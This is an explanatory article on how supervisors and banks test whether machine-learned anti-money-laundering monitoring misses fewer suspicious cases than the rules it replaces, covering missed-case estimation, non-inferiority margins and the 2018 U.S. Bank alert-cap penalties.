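# How regulators decide whether machine-learned transaction monitoring is as safe as the rules it replaces

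## What transaction monitoring is and what it means to replace its rules

Transaction monitoring is the automated search of customers' transactions for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies or purchases until they look like lawful income. Laws in most countries require banks to watch for it and report suspicions. A public authority, called the supervisor, examines the banks and can penalize those that do this badly.

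For decades banks have relied mainly on rule-based systems, which apply conditions that people write in advance, such as cash deposits above a set sum within a week. *BlazingAML* (2026), a paper on high-speed searches of transaction networks, still describes rules as the main technique in use. The alternative is a learned system, a model whose scoring is fitted to data. Banks that want to switch usually argue that the learned system does at least as well as the rules. A supervisor has to judge that claim, and the judgment depends largely on what "as well" means.

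### From a payment to a report

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, whether or not they suspect anything. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. A customer might deposit $3,000 in cash every day or two, and no single deposit would look unusual. US bank examiners work from a manual published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the federal supervisors. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act), gives a sample filter for this pattern, which looks for cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.

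The bank's core system records each deposit, and the monitoring software reads those records. When the tenth deposit brings the 15-day total to $30,000, the software produces an alert, which sends the customer's case to a human analyst. The analyst looks up what the bank knows about the customer's work, income and past behaviour, and may search news reports. Analysts close many alerts at this stage because the unusual activity has an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house.

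If nothing explains the deposits, the analyst recommends a suspicious activity report, and a senior employee or a committee decides whether to file it with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The bank normally has 30 days to file from when its review gives it reason to suspect, not from the alert. It does not have to establish that a crime took place, and it may not tell the customer about the report. The FFIEC manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". So when a bank counts the suspicious cases its system caught, it is mostly counting its staff's judgements, and rarely proven laundering.

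### How a rule and a learned system treat the same customer

The sample filter adds up a customer's cash deposits over the last 15 days and alerts if the total is $30,000 or more. Anyone at the bank can read the rule and explain why it fired, but a launderer who guesses the threshold can stop at $29,000. The manual describes the same weakness in a cruder filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day. That filter will miss customers who keep their deposits slightly below the limit, as people who structure deposits commonly do.

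Rules also use little information about the customer. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, points out in *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* that rules mostly cover activity within a fixed period, such as a day or a month, and leave out earlier history and context. A learned system can use the customer's profile, older transactions, previous alerts and their outcomes, earlier reports to the authorities, and intelligence from the police or other banks in the same group.

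To use such material, the bank turns each customer into a list of numbers, called features, such as the cash total for 15 days, the ratio of that total to the customer's usual month, the age of the account, and the share of the money that leaves within a day. In the most common design, developers then fit a model to past cases that analysts have marked as suspicious or innocent. The model gives each new customer a score. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (August 2025), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, treats this score as the probability that the activity is suspicious. Other designs use no marked cases and look for unusual behaviour.

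Suppose two customers have each deposited $30,000 in the same ten instalments. One runs a café and has banked similar takings for four years. The other is a student who opened the account last month and sends the money abroad each evening. The rule treats them alike. A learned system might score the café owner at 0.03 and the student at 0.85, and if the bank has set its cut-off at 0.5, only the student's case goes to an analyst. Someone at the bank still has to choose a threshold, but it is now a score instead of a sum of money. The old rules can also affect what the model learns. If most of the labelled cases used to train it began as alerts from those rules, it has few examples of the laundering they missed.

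### The four outcomes

With either kind of monitoring system, each customer falls into one of four groups. The table uses invented figures for a bank with 100,000 customers, 100 of whom are doing something that a fully informed analyst would find suspicious. The bank's rules produce 1,000 alerts.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity | Correct alert: 40 | Missed case: 60 |
| Innocent activity | False alarm: 960 | Correct silence: 98,940 |

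Two ratios summarise the table. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be suspicious, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of suspicious cases that produce an alert, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The low precision is realistic. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) cites earlier work that found 95 to 98% of rule-generated alerts to be false alarms. The recall figure is invented, and a real bank would struggle to measure its own. Its analysts review every alert, so it knows about the 960 false alarms, but it learns of the 60 missed cases only if it looks for them, for instance by reviewing a sample of activity that fell just short of an alert.

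If the bank lowers its threshold from $30,000 to $20,000, every customer who produced an alert before still does, and some others now do too. The number of missed cases therefore falls or stays the same, while the number of false alarms rises or stays the same. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Since innocent customers outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1 at this bank, most of the added customers will probably be innocent, and the bank will get more false alarms for each additional suspicious customer it finds.

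A bank can investigate only as many alerts as its analysts have time to review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares a rule-based system that produces about 1,066 alerts per 10,000 transactions with learned alternatives. At a hypothetical million transactions a day and 20 minutes per alert, reviewing the rule-based system's alerts would take 35,533 hours a day, or nearly 6,000 analysts working six productive hours each. The paper estimates the learned system's workload at roughly a thousandth of that.

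Changing the threshold of a single monitoring system can reduce missed cases only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. A different system that sorts customers better can have fewer of both, which is the promise of learned monitoring. A drop in alerts does not show that a bank has achieved this, because a system can also produce fewer alerts by missing more cases. The Rwandan study presents its learned system as a way to bring up the few alerts most likely to be laundering, and expressly not as a way of "finding most laundering".

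### What the law asks for

Most anti-money-laundering laws require a bank's monitoring to be adequate for its risks but let the bank choose the technique. In the United States, FFIEC's manual says a bank must have a reasonably designed compliance programme, with ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions. The system should be as sophisticated as the bank's risk profile requires, so a large bank with many foreign customers needs more than a small rural one. The manual covers both rule-based systems and "intelligent" ones that adapt to past activity, and it acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would give more weight to a programme's effectiveness and less to technical compliance. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the proposal also acknowledges that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction.

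Article 26 of the European Union's new regulation, which takes effect on 10 July 2027 (International Banker, *One Rulebook, One Supervisor*, 2026), requires banks to check that transactions fit what they know of the customer, the customer's business and the customer's risk profile, and to pick out those that need a closer look (Better Regulation, *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship*, 2024). The article does not specify a method. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines on it in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, the draft allows manual, automated or mixed monitoring, provided that the bank can explain it, tests it regularly, documents it and keeps it proportionate to its risks. Under the draft, owning advanced technology does not by itself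 prove that a bank's monitoring is adequate, and a bank that materially changes its monitoring logic should follow a documented plan for making the transition and validating the result. AMLA issued the final guidelines on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, 2026).

To call a model "as good as the rules" is therefore usually to compare it with one bank's existing practice. The bank's managers chose those rules and set the thresholds at their own discretion. The rules may be excellent, or they may have fallen short of the legal duty for years.

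### Four ways in

A bank can add a learned system without switching off any of its existing rules, and how it adds the system determines whether it could start missing cases it used to catch.

The least drastic use of a model is to rank alerts. The rules still produce their 1,000 alerts, and the model sorts them so that analysts start with those most likely to be suspicious. If the analysts finish the list, they still review the same 40 suspicious customers, some of them sooner, so ranking creates no new missed cases. If they routinely run out of time after 600 alerts, nobody reviews the other 400, and the bank is in effect suppressing them.

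Under suppression, the model closes the alerts it scores as harmless before any analyst sees them. HKMA describes systems whose preliminary assessments replace the first rounds of manual checking, which is where most of the labour savings come from. Suppose the model closes 500 of the 1,000 alerts, and two of those 500 were suspicious. Missed cases rise from 60 to 62, and the model cannot offset the increase by finding new cases, because it only scores alerts the rules have already raised. According to CMS's summary, AMLA's draft allows automatic closing only where automated analysis has found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because suspicious alerts are wrongly closed when the automated analysis misses those signs.

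When a model is added to the rules, the rules stay on and the model passes further customers to the analysts. Everything the rules caught still produces an alert, so adding the model doesn't itself create new missed cases. But it makes the queue longer, and hurried analysts may wrongly dismiss some of the alerts in it.

When a bank replaces its rules with a learned system, it switches the rules off. The new system can catch suspicious customers the rules missed, but it can also miss some they caught. Suppose the learned system at the invented bank produces 500 alerts, of which 45 are suspicious. Thirty of those 45 involve customers the rules also caught, and 15 involve customers the rules missed. Another ten suspicious customers whom the rules used to catch now produce no alert. Banks can also combine rules with learned models, as the Wolfsberg Group recommends. If a bank retires some of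 its rules when it does this, that part of the change is a replacement.

### Three readings of "at least as safe"

An equivalence claim is the claim that a new system is at least as safe as its baseline, the existing system the bank compares it with. In the invented replacement, the baseline is the set of rules, and the example shows how much such a claim can leave unresolved.

If "as safe" means that the total number of missed cases does not rise, the model is as safe as the rules, because missed cases fell from 60 to 55. This reading is appealing because it tracks how much suspicious activity gets past the bank. It is also easier to test than it looks. If analysts examine every alert from both systems on the same transactions and by the same standard, the difference in missed cases equals the difference in catches, 45 against 40, so nobody needs to know how many cases both systems missed.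 But a total treats all cases as equal. The model would be a bad replacement if the 10 cases it lost were terrorist financing and the 15 it gained were petty tax fraud.

A case-by-case reading requires the new system to catch everything that the rules caught. Here the replacement fails because it misses ten customers that they caught. Any system that passes this test also passes the total test on the same transactions, but not the other way round. Under suppression the two tests are equivalent, because a filter can only lose cases. The bank must therefore either show that the filter loses none or ask the supervisor to accept a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, that still counts as "no worse".

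The Wolfsberg Group rejects the case-by-case standard. It argues that a better approach may not detect everything a bank once considered suspicious, because imprecise old rules produced many reports of little use to the police. It still sees value in checking the quality of the reports that the old system found and the new one missed. The argument has some force because the decision to file is so subjective. But it comes from the institutions that pay for the false alarms, and it lets a bank dismiss the ten missed customers by deciding afterwards that they were never very suspicious. The argument is much more credible if the bank rates the quality of its old reports before it learns which ones the new system misses.

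In the legal sense, the new system is equivalent if it meets the duty that the rules had to meet. Neither of the other tests determines this. A system that catches every case the rules caught may be inadequate if the rules were inadequate to the bank's risks. A system that misses a few of those cases may still be lawful, because the duty has never been to catch everything.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who argues in a safety case that an AI system is at least as safe as what it replaces has to choose among the same three readings, and evidence for one reading may give little support to the others.

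## How missed cases are estimated when most are never discovered

Analysts investigate only what the monitoring system flags, so a laundering scheme that never triggered a rule usually remains in the bank's records as ordinary business. To estimate how much a system misses, a bank needs evidence from outside those records, or at least a way to estimate the bias in them.

### Verdicts only on what the rules noticed

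Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court can learn whether defendants return for trial only if they are free in the meantime, so the data leave out everyone who stayed in jail.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical cancer-screening programme with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if patients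 without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as those with biopsies in the same scan group, there are about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The scan would then detect about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

A bank that reviews only its alerts never checks the transactions its system didn't flag. The only cases it knows about are those the system caught, so the system appears to miss none.

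Investigators' verdicts are also less certain than a biopsy result. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulated data for laundering research, notes that investigators may flag a transaction out of caution, and that their labels are hard to verify because the authorities give little feedback. Cases that the system misses or an investigator wrongly closes are labelled innocent in the data. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of Norwegian insurance claims, adds that using machine learning to optimise reports may make compliance more efficient without reducing crime.

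These gaps also affect what a model can learn. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) gives two conditions under which a model trained only on flagged customers can properly score everyone else. Among customers with the same features, those the old system flagged must be just as likely to be suspicious as the rest. Every kind of customer who might be suspicious must also have had some chance of being flagged. Fixed rules break the second condition. A customer who never goes above $29,000 has no chance of triggering a $30,000 rule, so the model has to extrapolate to such customers from others. The extrapolation may be correct, but the bank can't confirm that from its records.

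Some newer methods don't assume that unreviewed customers are innocent. *MINT* (2026), a model for finding anomalies in payment networks, treats each unverified account during training as partly illicit and partly innocent, in proportions set by an estimated illicit share. This can improve the model, but it doesn't measure missed cases, because the developers supply the illicit share as an input.

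### An invented bank with known answers

Methods for estimating missed cases are easiest to judge when the true number of suspicious cases is known. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customer-months, each covering one customer's activity in one month. A fully informed analyst would find 1,000 of them suspicious. The rules raise 20,000 alerts and catch 400 of the suspicious cases, while a learned system raises 8,000 alerts and catches 500.

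| Suspicious cases | Learned system alerts | Learned system silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alert | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Rules silent | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Replacing the rules with the learned system would find 150 suspicious cases that the rules missed but lose 50 that they caught. The learned system is better overall, with a recall of 50% against 40%, and it would need less than half as many reviews. But it would still miss half of all suspicious cases, including 450 that the rules also missed. A real bank can fill in only parts of this table.

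### Back-testing and the parallel run

The easiest method is back-testing, which runs the new system on old transactions and checks how many past reports it would have caught. At the invented bank, the learned system finds 350 of the rules' 400 cases, or 87.5%. The rules score 100% because the test set consists of the cases they caught. The test doesn't count the 150 new cases the learned system finds, so it makes the better system look worse. Any back-test has this bias if the reported cases all began as alerts from the old system. They did in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020), which back-tested a model at a Norwegian bank.

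Back-testing works well for measuring how many of the cases caught by the old system the new one would miss. It therefore suits suppression, which can only lose cases. For a full replacement, it measures the losses but not any additional cases the new system would catch.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same imbalance in small loans. If a loan officer approved someone whom the new system would have refused, the repayment record shows which was right. If the officer refused someone whom the system would have accepted, there was no loan, so the lender can't find out whether that person would have repaid one. A bank, by contrast, can still investigate a customer whom the rules ignored, so its difficulty is mostly the cost of investigating.

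In a parallel run, the bank operates both systems on the same transactions, and analysts review the alerts from both. The invented bank would then find all 550 cases that either system caught, including the 50 that only the rules caught and the 150 that only the new model caught. Analysts should not know which system raised an alert, because a reviewer who distrusts the new model may dismiss its alerts too readily.

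The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) urges regulators to reject this method, and Part II calls it an artefact of a less advanced testing environment. The group prefers to assess the new model on historical data. This is faster, because a bank can run a model over last year's transactions in much less than a year. But the historical test is equally informative only if analysts also investigate the new alerts it produces. Part II does expect experts to rate a sample of them. Without that step, the test counts only cases the bank had already reported.

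A parallel run still does not reveal the 450 cases that neither system detected. Part II defines recall as the share of "all known instances of suspicious activity" that a model identifies. After the parallel run, the invented bank knows of 550 cases, so by this definition the learned system's recall is 91% and the rules' is 73%. These figures rank the two systems correctly but greatly overstate their true recall, which is 50% for the learned system and 40% for the rules.

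### Why the overlap gives the wrong total

One possible way to estimate the missing 450 is capture-recapture, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many events two incomplete registers both missed. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies it to deaths in official and church records. If *a* deaths appear in both sources, *b* only in the first and *c* only in the second, the estimated number missing from both is *b* × *c* / *a*.

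For the invented bank, this gives 50 × 150 / 350, or about 21 cases missed by both systems. The estimated total is 400 × 500 / 350, or about 571 cases. In fact, both systems missed 450 cases, and the true total is 1,000.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a case found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the other. If independent systems caught 40% and 50% of 1,000 cases, about 200 cases would overlap. Here the overlap is 350, because both systems read the same payment data and the same crude schemes are easy for both to detect. A patient launderer whose payments look like a shop's takings is hard for both to detect. The two systems have found most of the easy cases, but the large overlap makes it seem that they have found nearly all cases.

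In health research, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, explains that the estimated total is too low when cases found by one source are more likely to be found by another, and it strongly recommends using at least three sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, cites earlier work that the assumption that sources are independent cannot be directly tested. In Bohol, researchers found two official sources so interdependent that they merged them and compared the result with the church's records. A bank's rules and its learned system are more like the two official sources, while referrals from branch staff would be closer to the church's records.

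### Looking below the threshold

Below-threshold testing means reviewing a sample of activity that fell just short of triggering an alert. If a rule alerts at $30,000 in deposits, the bank might review customers who deposited between $27,000 and $30,000. If a learned system alerts at a score of 0.50, the bank might review activity that scored between 0.45 and 0.50.

Suppose the invented bank does this for its learned system and finds 12 suspicious cases among 800 customer-months. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would then require about 67 reviews for each extra case, compared with 16 for each case found through its current alerts. The bank can use this comparison to set the cut-off. A high yield just below the cut-off is a clear sign that it is too high, and U.S. Bank had seen such signs in its own tests before it was penalized in 2018.

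A low yield is much less reassuring. The 12 cases leave 488 others, many of which may score near zero because the model's training data contained nothing like them. According to the Wolfsberg Group, banks typically lower thresholds only slightly, by 10% for example, which is unlikely to improve detection much. The group suggests using reviews below the alert threshold to test entirely new models. This could find cases that the current model scores near zero, but only if the new models flag them.

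### Random samples and their cost

Only random sampling gives every customer-month without an alert a chance of review, including those that no model scores as unusual. But suspicious cases are so rare that a random sample may contain none. For example, analysts might review 3,000 of the 992,000 customer-months that the learned system leaves without an alert and find nothing suspicious, even if the system has missed some cases.

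If a share *p* of the unalerted activity is suspicious, the chance that *n* random reviews all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). With 3,000 clean reviews, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 992 out of 992,000. The system could therefore still be missing 992 cases, nearly twice as many as it catches, even though the sample contained none.

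The system actually misses 500 suspicious customer-months, about one in 1,984 of those without an alert. A sample of 3,000 would contain 1.5 of them on average. About 22% of the time it would contain none, and the bank would find no missed cases even though the system misses half of all suspicious activity.

To bring the upper bound down to 50 missed cases, the bank would need about 59,500 reviews, all of them clean. That is more than seven times the number of alerts the system raises. With 500 missed cases, a sample that large should turn up about 30 of them, so the reviews wouldn't all be clean, but the bank would have a decent estimate of the real number.

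Small samples also give unstable estimates when they do find missed cases. Each suspicious case in the sample of 3,000 stands for about 331 in the whole unalerted population, so the bank estimates its system's recall at 60% if analysts find one and 43% if they find two. In the screening example of Cronin and Vickers, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had their diagnosis verified. Five repetitions on the same people produced accuracy scores between 0.55 and 0.85, compared with a true score of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

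This assumes that reviewers recognise every suspicious case they review. If they notice only half, the upper bound on missed cases after 3,000 reviews that find nothing is about 1,984 instead of 992.

### Planted cases and later information

A bank can check both the system and the reviewers by planting cases. It adds made-up laundering to a copy of its data and counts how much the system flags. Researchers go further and simulate all the transactions, so they know every guilty account. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, which uses synthetic data, the learned system raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. But its average precision over all levels of recall was about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the alerts were so accurate, an average that low means the system missed the great majority of cases. A bank using real data would have seen that the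 alerts were accurate, but could not have calculated the average because it would not have known the total number of cases. According to the paper, its numbers do not transfer to real platforms.

Synthetic cases can test only what their designers thought of. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that added 25 simulated laundering accounts to data from a Vietnamese bank and found some of them easy to identify. They remark that this may depend heavily on how the researchers simulated the accounts. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests a detection system on simulated payments. The same author wrote the simulator and the detector, and the paper acknowledges that the planted patterns may be easier to separate than real ones. The simulator does imitate the labelling problem, since only 14.5% of its criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard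 schemes. The paper therefore treats its ranking of models as a ranking under biased labels.

Tuning the simulation to real records makes the transactions more realistic but may leave out the kinds of cases the old system missed. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) presents a data set of 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, modelled on data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. It is not obvious how the data set could include cases that never produced an alert at Spar Nord.

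Information from outside the monitoring system is scarcer and more useful. Police may ask for a customer's records, a court may convict someone, or a cashier may report a customer who seemed frightened. The Wolfsberg Group recommends using reports that began with sources such as staff referrals to assess what automated monitoring missed. The bank starts with suspicious customers and checks whether the system had flagged them, which takes far fewer reviews than random sampling. If police asked the invented bank about 40 customers and the learned system had flagged 18 of them, the bank would estimate the system's recall at 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 60%. Reviewing 3,000 cases at random would give a worse estimate.

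The bank has to leave out any investigation that began with its own report, or it will again be testing the system on cases it already caught. The remaining cases are still skewed, because police pursue some crimes harder than others and cashiers can't flag online customers they never meet. Cases can also reach the bank years late, and many never do. Jullum and colleagues note that a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect is guilty.

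### What counts as "no worse"

Suppose the bank runs both systems in parallel, and the new system misses 30 of the 400 cases the rules found but finds 25 that the rules missed, a net loss of 5. The result might have been somewhat different in another period by chance alone. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the net change between a loss of about 20 and a gain of about 10. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This proves little, because a smaller test would have a wider interval, making that result more likely.

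Drug trials deal with this through the non-inferiority test, in which researchers set the largest loss they will accept, called the margin, before the trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires the whole 95% interval to lie on the right side of that margin. If the bank had set its margin at 20 cases, or 5% of the rules' catches, the new system would barely pass. With a margin of 10 it would fail, although the observed loss was only 5. A bank that chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any system pass by choosing a wide enough one.

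EMA requires both clinical and statistical grounds for a non-inferiority margin and offers no universal rule. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until 31 May 2026, is meant to replace the older text. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, describes two limits that regulators use. The new drug should keep a good part of the old drug's effect, typically at least half, and it should lose no more than doctors would accept in return for its other advantages. The stricter limit applies.

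Only the second consideration, the trade-off, carries over easily to banks. If a new system had to keep only half of the old effect, it could catch 200 cases where the rules caught 400, and few supervisors would call that "no worse". It makes more sense to ask how many lost cases would be acceptable in return for 12,000 fewer alerts. The answer is a policy judgement and should differ by type of crime.

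Careless testing makes it easier for a new system to pass a non-inferiority test. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, notes that a trial unable to tell a good drug from a useless one can still find the new drug "no worse", and that the design has no internal check against this. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8 to 10%. Similarly, if a bank's tired analysts dismiss nearly every alert, any two monitoring systems will look alike. EMA recommends adding a placebo group as a check where it is ethical. A bank can add planted cases to the analysts' queue and see whether they notice them.

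### Small losses that add up

*Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how treatment can gradually deteriorate when a slightly worse drug passes as "no worse" than the last and becomes the standard for testing the next. If the invented bank replaced its system five times and lost the full 5% each time, its 400 catches would fall to 380, 361, 343, 326 and then 310, a loss of nearly a quarter. This is the worst case, since a system that passes the test will usually have lost less than the margin, and some replacements will be improvements.

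Banks are more exposed to this problem than medicine because each system also produces the records used to test its successor. Once the learned system replaces the rules, the cases it misses no longer appear among the reports, so the next back-test shows it catching 100% of reported cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the general case of a model whose decisions determine which outcomes its developers observe. It treats learning only from those outcomes as a naive solution.

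*A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, proposes tying each new margin at least partly to the original placebo trials, not only to the latest competitor. A bank could similarly keep a fixed collection of old cases, including some from police and staff, and test every later system on it. The bank would need to add new cases regularly, because launderers change their methods and a system can keep detecting the old cases while missing newer schemes.

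## U.S. Bank, 2018: penalties for a rule-based system known to miss cases

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, spent about five years measuring what its transaction monitoring missed. The results were bad, and in April 2012 it stopped the tests and left the system unchanged. In February 2018 the bank and its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, settled with federal prosecutors and three other federal authorities for $613 million. The fullest accounts are FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Statement of Facts*, which the company accepted as accurate when it settled.

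### A cut-off set by the size of the staff

The bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004, which combined two methods. One, known at the bank as the Security Blanket, scored each transaction every month for how unusual it was for that customer. The other was a set of 22 written rules, called queries. The authorities objected to how few alerts the bank let these methods produce, not to the methods themselves.

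On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, whereas an ordinary threshold produces more alerts when there is more unusual activity. The bank reviewed 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although it had grown. Under a cap, whether a transaction gets reviewed depends on what other customers are doing. If 500 transactions score above 0.8 in one month and 1,000 do in the next, analysts with a cap of 500 see only half of the second group.

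The bank also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. For several queries on wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 those queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and analysts reviewed fewer than 100. Another setting stopped the queries from flagging an account again within 90 days of an alert, even if that alert had led to a suspicious activity report. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three queries in 2013 concluded that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

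The bank set the caps to fit its staffing. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. In internal documents from as early as 2005, the bank acknowledged that staffing levels increasingly determined the caps.

### What the tests found

From at least 2007, the bank tested below the alert threshold on several queries by reviewing a small monthly sample of items that fell less than 10% short of it. By October 2009, analysts had reviewed 47 items and filed suspicious activity reports on 17 of them, or 36%, though the internal memo with these figures gave the rate as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the past year's filing rates at 30% to 80% for the four queries tested. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

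If 95 to 98% of rule-generated alerts are false alarms, as the research cited earlier found, only 2 to 5% point to suspicious activity. The items U.S. Bank left unreviewed were at least ten times as likely to need a report as a typical alert.

The samples came from just below the cut-off, so their rates do not apply to everything beneath it. When the bank later reviewed 24,179 additional alerts from past transactions, about 9% led to reports. That review also covered other gaps in monitoring, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the sample rates, but it is still high by industry standards.

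Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had too few investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it ended the tests. The reason recorded in the official minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed. The employee who devised this argument had acknowledged that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. The argument also did not account for the delay before they were reviewed. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to address. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's supervisor could ask to read them.

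That supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Its examiner had repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on staffing levels. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that included monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests. But bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. The OCC worked this out only in 2014, after assigning a new examiner who had once worked at the bank.

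### The look-back

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2015) required U.S. Bank to conduct a look-back, which is a review of past transactions to find suspicious activity that a bank should have reported at the time. The bank re-examined six-month periods for each gap in its monitoring and filed 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions.

| Gap in monitoring | Late reports | Value of transactions |
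|---|---|---|
| Limits on alerts | 1,528 | over $318 million |
| Money transfers by non-customers | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |

The alert limits account for 72% of the late reports. The second gap was that Western Union transfers made at the bank's branches by people without accounts never entered SearchSpace. Below-threshold testing could not have found these transfers because they were never scored.

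The total of 2,121 unreported cases is a minimum, because the review covered only part of the at least five years that the caps were in place. FinCEN expected that reviewing the rest would have found many more. A consultant also sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but the caps had suppressed, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them.

### What the penalties were for

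According to U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing for investors, the company owed $453 million to prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve under the settlement, after credits for overlapping penalties. The better-known figures of $528 million for prosecutors and $185 million for FinCEN double-count some of the money.

Each of these sums covered more than the alert caps. FinCEN's penalty was also for thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions. The prosecutors brought two charges, one for the inadequate programme and one for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. They agreed to defer prosecution for two years and then drop the charges if the company kept to the terms of the agreement. The $453 million owed to the prosecutors was formally a substitute for money that Tucker had moved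 through the bank. Better monitoring alone would not have fixed the failure to report him. SearchSpace raised an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother in 2011, but an analyst closed it before the bank's own staff had answered questions about the payments.

The authorities had to show different degrees of fault. In its 2015 order, the OCC found that the bank had violated the law by monitoring inadequately and failing to file required reports, but it made no finding about what anyone knew. The bank neither admitted nor denied the violations. So a bank that misses cases in good faith can still break the law if it misses them because its monitoring is inadequate. The order required improvements, including adequate staffing and "statistically valid" methods for setting thresholds. The OCC fined the bank more than two years later (OCC, 2018).

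FinCEN had to establish that the violations were willful. In a civil case, willfulness includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so the agency did not have to prove that anyone knew the conduct was illegal. It had already told the industry that it considered alert caps based on staffing reckless, so the caps alone might have been enough to establish willfulness. But the bank's tests made the case far easier, because they showed that staff knew the caps were causing the bank to miss suspicious activity and that the bank kept them anyway.

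U.S. Bank was penalized for having an inadequate system, not merely for missing some cases. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*, another chapter of the US examiners' manual, tells examiners not to criticize a bank solely for filing fewer reports than its peers. Because the bank knew its system was inadequate, the failure led to prosecution rather than just an order to fix it. The concealment also counted against the company, and the Federal Reserve (2018) ordered it to adopt procedures for giving examiners complete answers.

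In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN said staff had warned him as early as 2009 that the capped system was inadequate, and had reported that below-threshold tests were finding a substantial number of missed suspicious transactions. In a separate order dated 5 March, OCC (2020) fined him $50,000. According to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*, the OCC found that he had known of the critical staff shortage since 2009 and had neither acted on it nor told superiors. He neither admitted nor denied those findings.

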